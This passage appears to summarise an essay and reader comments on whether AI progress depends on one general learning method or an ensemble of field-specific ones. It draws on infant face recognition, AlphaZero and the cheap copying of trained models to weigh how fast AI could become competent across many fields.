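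The essay leans towards the ensemble view, mainly because of how human brains work. People with certain brain injuries can recognise objects but not faces or, in very rare cases, faces but not objects. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. If even face recognition narrows to the faces a baby usually sees, the brain seems unlikely to use one general method for everything. The essay treats this as weak evidence about machines, because evolution may never have found a compact design.

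A commenter objected that a learner might need special processes for each field but be able to produce them as required. The commenter argued that improving how it produced them would help in every field. The essay's author replied that this was the kind of ensemble intended, and that such an improvement would let the system learn new fields faster without making it more accurate in fields it already knew. For example, a better training procedure might have improved AlphaZero's play in all three games, but only after new training in each.

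Another commenter asked why an AI could not just learn all the fields, since it can run many copies at once. This is a serious problem for the essay's prediction of slow progress. Every lawyer who wants to practise medicine has to study for years, but a company can train a model on medicine once and then copy it as often as it likes. Even without transfer between fields, AI could therefore become competent in a great many of them quite quickly, provided that each had enough data or a good way to practise. A forecaster who took the ensemble view would have to check each field for these conditions.
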